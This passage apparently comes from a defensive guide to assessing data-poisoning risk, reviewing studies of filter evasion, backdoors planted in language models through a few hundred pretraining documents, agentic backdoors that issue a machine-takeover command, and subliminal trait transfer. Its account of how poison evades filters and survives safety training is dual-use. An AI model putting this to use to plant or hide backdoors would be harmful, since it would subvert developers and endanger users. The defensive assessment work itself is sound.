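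Zeng and colleagues' tests of disguised poison have a similar weakness. They altered poisoned images so that Meta-Sift would rate them as clean. This cut the success rate of Narcissus from 100% to between 6% and 10%, and that of a patch backdoor from 96% to about 90%. Meta-Sift still selected no poisoned images from either attack. But they optimised the disguise only to pass inspection, not to preserve the attack's effect. The disguise also worked against the filter models it was designed for, and failed only after the defender had trained new ones. An adversary who planned for that retraining might do better, but Zeng and colleagues leave open how to design such an attack.

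### Poison and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no filter can detect backdoors without making assumptions, because a trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the model more likely to predict "cat". A dataset could also contain cats in hats by accident. Even unaltered ImageNet has something like a trigger, since adding a tennis ball to another picture can make a model predict "tennis ball".

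If an adversary's dataset and an innocent one can be identical, a filter that sees only the samples must treat them the same way. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) supports this argument with evidence that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

Filters can still work when their assumptions hold. Some assume that poisoned samples form a separate group in feature space. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned samples don't help the model classify clean ones. An adversary who knows what a filter assumes can try to violate that assumption, for example by using a large but natural-looking trigger such as a hat.

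Khaddaj and colleagues' own detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k),$$

where $g(k)$ is the model's average output on examples with the feature when $k$ training samples contain it. A trigger that works with few samples has a high strength. If a natural feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better trigger, and a filter would have no reason to single out the planted one. That is reasonable if the owner wants to find the model's worst weakness. An owner who wants to know whether someone tampered with the data would still want to find a weaker planted trigger. The assumption is also harder to apply to targeted attacks, which have no trigger.

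### Starting from verified examples

Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, gets its information about the attack from a few samples that an expert has already identified as poisoned. In the standard CIFAR-10 test, the owner has 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. SAGE converts images to features with a network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100. It then gives each unverified image $i$ the score

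$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the image and verified example $j$, $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, and $\tau$ sets how much the closest examples count. SAGE removes images that score 0.5 or more.

Suppose $\tau$ is 10 and a poisoned image has a similarity of 0.9 to both verified poisoned images, 0.6 to the two clean ones from its class and 0.1 to the other 18. Its score is 0.95, so SAGE removes it. If one of the two clean examples from its class were actually poisoned and also had a similarity of 0.9, the score would drop to 0.65. If both were, it would be just under 0.5 and the image would stay. Han and colleagues assume that the examples verified as clean are clean, and did not test what happens when some are not.

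Across three targeted attacks and three pixel limits, SAGE caught an average of 480 to 500 of the 500 poisoned images and removed 769 to 995 images in total. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. The table compares SAGE with other filters against gradient matching with a pixel limit of 16. Deep k-NN removes images whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours in feature space, and EPIC removes images whose gradients are isolated from the rest.

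| Filter | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed | Attack success | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 480 | 417 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 186 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift, lowest 1,000 | 51 | 949 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,115 | 5% | 87.9% |

Filtering alone probably doesn't explain all of these results. Deep k-NN left 461 poisoned images in the training set, yet the attack success rate fell from 95% to 10%. Accuracy also fell by almost five points, although the filter removed less than 0.5% of the data. The models trained on filtered data may have differed from the undefended model in some other way that also weakened the attack. The number of poisoned images SAGE caught is better evidence for the method, because it doesn't depend on how the final model was trained.

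SAGE did less well in other tests. It cut Narcissus's success rate from 91% to 13%, but three other backdoor attacks still succeeded 27–46% of the time. On TinyImageNet it caught only about half of the poisoned images, though the attack success rate fell from 30% to 10%.

Finding the two poisoned examples could also take a lot of work, because most images flagged in a spot check would be false alarms that a forensic expert would have to rule out. An adversary could make the poisoned samples less alike, so that two verified examples reveal less about the rest. Han and colleagues discuss this attack but do not test it.

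### What to require of a filter

An assessor should ask for a test in which the adversary knows the filter and tries to get past it while keeping the attack effective. The phone maker's testers could train a copy of the filter on the adversary's 8,500 apps, create poisoned apps that pass the copy, and run the real filter on the full dataset. They should retrain the classifier on the remaining apps and check whether it accepts the target case. If the threat statement describes an adversary who doesn't know the filter, the testers can report that result separately.

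The assessor also needs to know how much clean data the filter removes and how much accuracy the model loses as a result. A filter that deletes 5% of the phone maker's 85,000 apps removes 4,250, ten times the number of poisoned apps. Deleting that many at random would catch about 21 of the 425 poisoned apps. The testers should therefore delete the same number of apps at random, retrain in the same way and compare the results. They should also check which clean apps the filter removes, since rare but legitimate kinds of app may be the most likely to look suspicious.

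Provenance checks can help when inspecting the samples reveals nothing suspicious. A fingerprint recorded when the owner first collected an app shows whether someone has changed it since, but not whether the developer was honest. The phone maker could also limit how many apps it accepts from one developer account. With a limit of five, an adversary would need at least 85 accounts to supply 425 poisoned apps, however ordinary each app looked. The assessor should check how hard it is to open that many accounts and whether the maker could tell that one person controlled them all.

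## Assessing a large language model

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers pretrain it on an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the web, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. An adversary might get poisoned samples into either set. The assessor still has to write a threat statement, measure the samples' effects and find out whether anyone would remove them, but most of these steps work differently for text.

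### Text supplies its own labels

The owner of a classifier can have trusted staff assign the labels. But in pretraining, the label at each position is the next token of the document, so whoever wrote the document chose both the input and the label. For example, if a web page states that the capital of France is Lyon, the text before "Lyon" is the input and "Lyon" is the label.

An adversary who writes a training document for a language model controls the labels, unlike in a clean-label attack on a classifier. The document can contain the trigger, followed by the kind of text the adversary wants the model to learn to write. The adversary then doesn't need a poisoning gradient, a surrogate model or knowledge of the target model's architecture.

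### 250 documents at four model sizes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many such documents an adversary needs. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a given amount of computation efficiently. At random points in the training data, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual data, and used three random seeds for every combination, for a total of 72 models.

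They measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of $T$ tokens, where $p_t$ is the probability that a language model gives to token $t$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\Big).$$

If a model gave every token in a text a probability of 1/4, the text's perplexity would be 4. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the text each model wrote with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, the increase was above 200 for every model size by the end of training.

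The table shows how small a share of the data 250 documents made up, and how many documents the adversary would have needed if success had required the same share as for the smallest model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share in 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
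| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

The experiment had no runs between 100 and 250 documents, so the minimum could be 120 for one model size and 240 for another. But the backdoors appeared at similar stages of training in models of different sizes, which makes a large difference unlikely.

### When the count matters and when the share does

Clean data dilutes the poison in the spam filter. If the owner had ten copies of each original message, the poisoned 20% message would move the boundary to 5.18% instead of 5.98%, and the filter would still catch the 5.5% message. The clean and poisoned messages affect the same slope and intercept, so each clean message pulls the boundary back.

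A backdoor can largely avoid this pull because clean documents don't contain the trigger. Suppose each poisoned document closes 1% of the remaining gap between what the model writes after the trigger and what the adversary wants. The gap shrinks to 37% of its original size after 100 poisoned documents, 8% after 250 and less than 1% after 500. If clean documents don't affect the gap, these figures are the same whether a million or a hundred million of them come in between.

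Souly and colleagues' smaller experiments support this explanation. They continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on. It needed more samples when many fell into the same batch. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.

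They found the same pattern when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. A formula fitted to those results gives the attack success rate for $k$ poisoned samples in a set of $n$:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}} .$$

According to the formula, an attack needs about 30 poisoned samples in a set of 1,000 to succeed 80% of the time, and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula, so an assessor shouldn't use it to predict results for another model. The number of samples needed also depends on how the owner trains the model. In fine-tuning tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

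Adding clean data can make poison more effective. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) measured how often fine-tuned models answered in German. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no effect, but in one run a model trained on 2,500 poisoned examples mixed with 97,500 clean ones answered in German 92% of the time. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once batches averaged less than one poisoned example. An assessor who varies only the number of poisoned samples could therefore miss the most damaging mixture.

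The share still matters when the adversary wants to make the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models pretrained on poisoned data with clean models of the same design. They found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was approximately

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and the stage of training. If these two stay the same, an adversary facing ten times as much data needs ten times as much poison to do the same damage. Availability attacks may therefore get harder as datasets grow, while some backdoors don't.

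### From gibberish to harmful actions

Gibberish is convenient to test because researchers can measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to study at that stage, since a model without safety training will often continue harmful text anyway. Souly and colleagues therefore didn't show that 250 pretraining documents would be enough to teach a model a more harmful behaviour. They also didn't test any model above 13 billion parameters, and leading models are much larger.

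Their backdoors may not survive later training either. Further pretraining on clean data gradually weakened the German backdoor. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia it fell almost to zero. This test probably favours the defender too much, because the examples directly corrected the backdoor's behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an adversary has planted can't choose examples so well.

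Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful behaviour and a fuller training process. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned, then trained each model as an agent that runs commands on a computer. This later training used only clean data and had three stages: imitating good answers, learning from preferences between answers, and practising tasks with automatic rewards. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that would let the adversary control the user's machine.

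| Parameters | Trigger occurs in the user's own request | Adversary has to insert the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The figures show the percentage of prompts for which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. This measure suits an adversary who can try many times, but the success rate for a single attempt is lower. An average of about 8% per attempt could give a result of 92.7% over 32 attempts.

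These results show that a harmful backdoor can survive clean later training, but at the 0.1% poison budget the adversary would have supplied around 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 that had been enough to produce gibberish, the largest agent produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts containing an inserted trigger. The rate was lower still, at 0.8%, with about 50,000 documents, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance because they trained only one model at each of these budgets. They didn't test the smaller budgets with the more successful kind of trigger. The results therefore don't support 250 documents as a general threshold for dangerous behaviour, nor do they show that 2,500 is a safe number, since it failed in only one setting.

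How the adversary wrote the documents also made a large difference. With the same budget and trigger, one kind of document succeeded for 92.7% of prompts at the largest size and another for 3.2%. An assessor who tried only the second kind would have badly underestimated the risk.

### Are larger models more susceptible?

An early test suggested that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 poisoned samples and reported that a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified more than twice as often as one with 770 million. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues call the 2023 paper's findings mixed, because its second test, meant to reduce general performance, found the largest model less susceptible than the smaller ones.

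In a broader comparison, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. The poisoned examples in one set were compliant answers to harmful requests, and those in another were politically biased answers. Those in the third planted a backdoor that made the model write insecure code if the prompt gave a certain year. They scored each model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning and calculated how the change depended on model size within each series.

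After five passes through the data, larger models had learned significantly more from the harmful and biased answers. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more on the harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1. That is a modest effect for such a difference in size. The code backdoor showed the same trend, but the p-value was 0.13, so it could be chance.

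One series, Gemma 2, probably showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest that its training, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, might explain this. Alternatively, the smallest Gemma 2 model may have been unusually easy to poison, which would make the larger ones look resistant by comparison. Across the other series, the trend for the code backdoor was significant too.

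The lowest poisoned share in these tests was 0.5%, or 25 examples, which is a plausible number for fine-tuning but a very high share for pretraining. Hu and colleagues' results fill part of that gap. They trained all their models on the same amount of text, so differences in the data can't explain why attacks succeeded more often on the larger ones. But they tested only three sizes, all small by current standards. Souly and colleagues' larger models were about as easy to poison as their smaller ones, despite being trained on far more clean text. If clean text dilutes the poison at all, the larger models must have learned more from each poisoned document.

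The evidence therefore gives an owner little reason to expect a larger model to be safer. The owner also can't assume that the trend holds for the largest models, since one series out of eight already seems to break it.

### Damage that benchmarks don't measure

Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size after pretraining. On ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned agents never produced the harmful command. Good benchmark results are therefore no evidence against a backdoor.

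False facts can also be hard to find because a model can repeat them and still perform well on other tasks. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* inserted incorrect biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. The model repeated them but kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. This attack requires direct access to the model, so its success rate doesn't apply to an adversary who can only add documents. But an assessor looking for false facts that came from training data would face the same problem. If 10 of 10,000 medical facts were wrong, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen facts would on average include one of them and lower the score by 0.1 percentage points.

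An owner of a medical model could instead choose facts whose corruption would do the most harm, such as drug doses and interactions, and check the model's answers about them against a trusted reference. Clinicians could also review answers from the poisoned and clean models without knowing which model wrote them. Their review would catch harmful advice that doesn't contradict any of the chosen facts.

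### When there is nothing to see in the data

Some training data can change a model's behaviour without containing any visible sign of the change. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeat the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They then remove every answer that contains anything but numbers, so an inspector could read the whole dataset and find nothing else. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student may then name the cat as its favourite animal more often than before.

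A model with two parameters, $u$ and $v$, shows how this could happen. Its output for numbers equals $u + v$, and its liking for cats equals $u$. The student starts with both parameters at zero. The teacher has $u = 0.2$ and $v = 0$, so its output for numbers is 0.2. Training the student to match that output raises both its parameters equally, to 0.1. The student's liking for cats therefore rises to 0.1, half the teacher's, although the training data covered only numbers. If liking for cats equalled $u - v$ instead, the student's would stay at zero.

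This resembles gradient alignment. Training on numbers moves the student in the direction (1, 1), and its liking for cats rises fastest in the direction (1, 0). The cosine between them is 0.71. For the student whose liking depends on $u - v$, the cosine is 0. The example suggests that a trait will pass more easily between two models that connect the behaviours in the same way, as they might if both came from the same original model.

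The analogy is imperfect because gradient alignment compares two models under the same attack, while the two directions here belong to one model and concern two behaviours. The teacher also doesn't calculate samples to move the student in a chosen direction. An assessor could measure the cosine for a real student, but none of these experiments tested whether it predicts which traits will transfer.

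Nief and colleagues also dispute how general the effect is. They trained their students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 correction has about 66,000 parameters instead of 17 million. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one test, they taught a student to like wolves. It mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training, and afterwards in 50% with the system prompt used in training but only 13% with no system prompt.

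They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Their evidence is good for the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues' strongest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method isn't public. An owner who uses LoRA on text written by another model should still test for unexpected changes, both with the system prompt used in training and with others. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that some poisoned data still affected models after the researchers applied several defences to the dataset.

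### Running the test on a language model

The owner of a large language model needs surrogate models to test for pretraining poisoning, because pretraining the full model again for every poison budget would be too expensive. The adversary can write poisoned documents without one. An assessor could poison a series of smaller models with the same kind of data and see how the result changes with size, or continue training from a saved copy of the model, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia. Either test has to include the later training stages, because an attack that works before safety training may stop working afterwards.

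People can't inspect data on this scale. If the documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's training set were as long on average as the poisoned ones, the set contained about 155 million documents. An inspector would probably recognise a page of gibberish, but a random sample of 10,000 documents would have only a 1.6% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones.

A filter can check every document, but its miss rate has to be very low. If an attack needs 250 documents, the adversary has to submit 5,000 when the filter misses 5% of the poisoned ones, and 25,000 when it misses 1%. The threat statement should therefore give both the number of documents an adversary could submit and the number likely to remain after filtering.

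Fine-tuning is much easier to test. Suppose the phone maker fine-tunes an open language model on 20,000 customer conversations to answer support questions. Its testers could add harmless poisoned examples that make the model answer in German after a made-up phrase. They might try 25, 50, 100 and 200 examples, running each test several times, and compare the results with models trained only on clean conversations. They should use the maker's normal learning rate and batch size, and vary the amount of clean data in case a different mixture makes the poison more effective.

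The testers then have to count how often the model switches to German with the phrase, without it, and with similar phrases. If it never does so in 300 independent attempts with the phrase, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. If a million customers use the model, an adversary gets many more attempts than that. Since the number of examples needed may depend on the behaviour, the testers should repeat the experiment with a safe imitation of something the maker fears, such as sending customers to an unapproved web address.

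| Step | For the classifiers tested earlier | For a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Stating what the adversary knows and controls | Specify the data, features, algorithm, labels and budget | Specify the training stage, the number of documents submitted and kept, and who can supply the trigger; writing a document also sets its labels |
| Calculating the worst case | Optimise samples with the poisoning gradient | Try several ways of writing the documents, and vary the budget and the amount of clean data |
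| Measuring vulnerability | Compare gradients, or rank target cases before attacking them | Measure success for each behaviour and model size, after all later training and over repeated attempts |
| Choosing surrogate models | The adversary needs them to calculate samples | The adversary may not need any; the owner needs smaller models or saved copies to make testing affordable |
| Testing inspection by experts | Measure how many poisoned samples inspectors miss | Feasible for small fine-tuning sets; pretraining data is too large, and some harmful data may show nothing unusual |
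| Screening by machine | Test the filter against an adversary who knows it | Do the same, and work out how many documents the adversary must submit for enough to get through |
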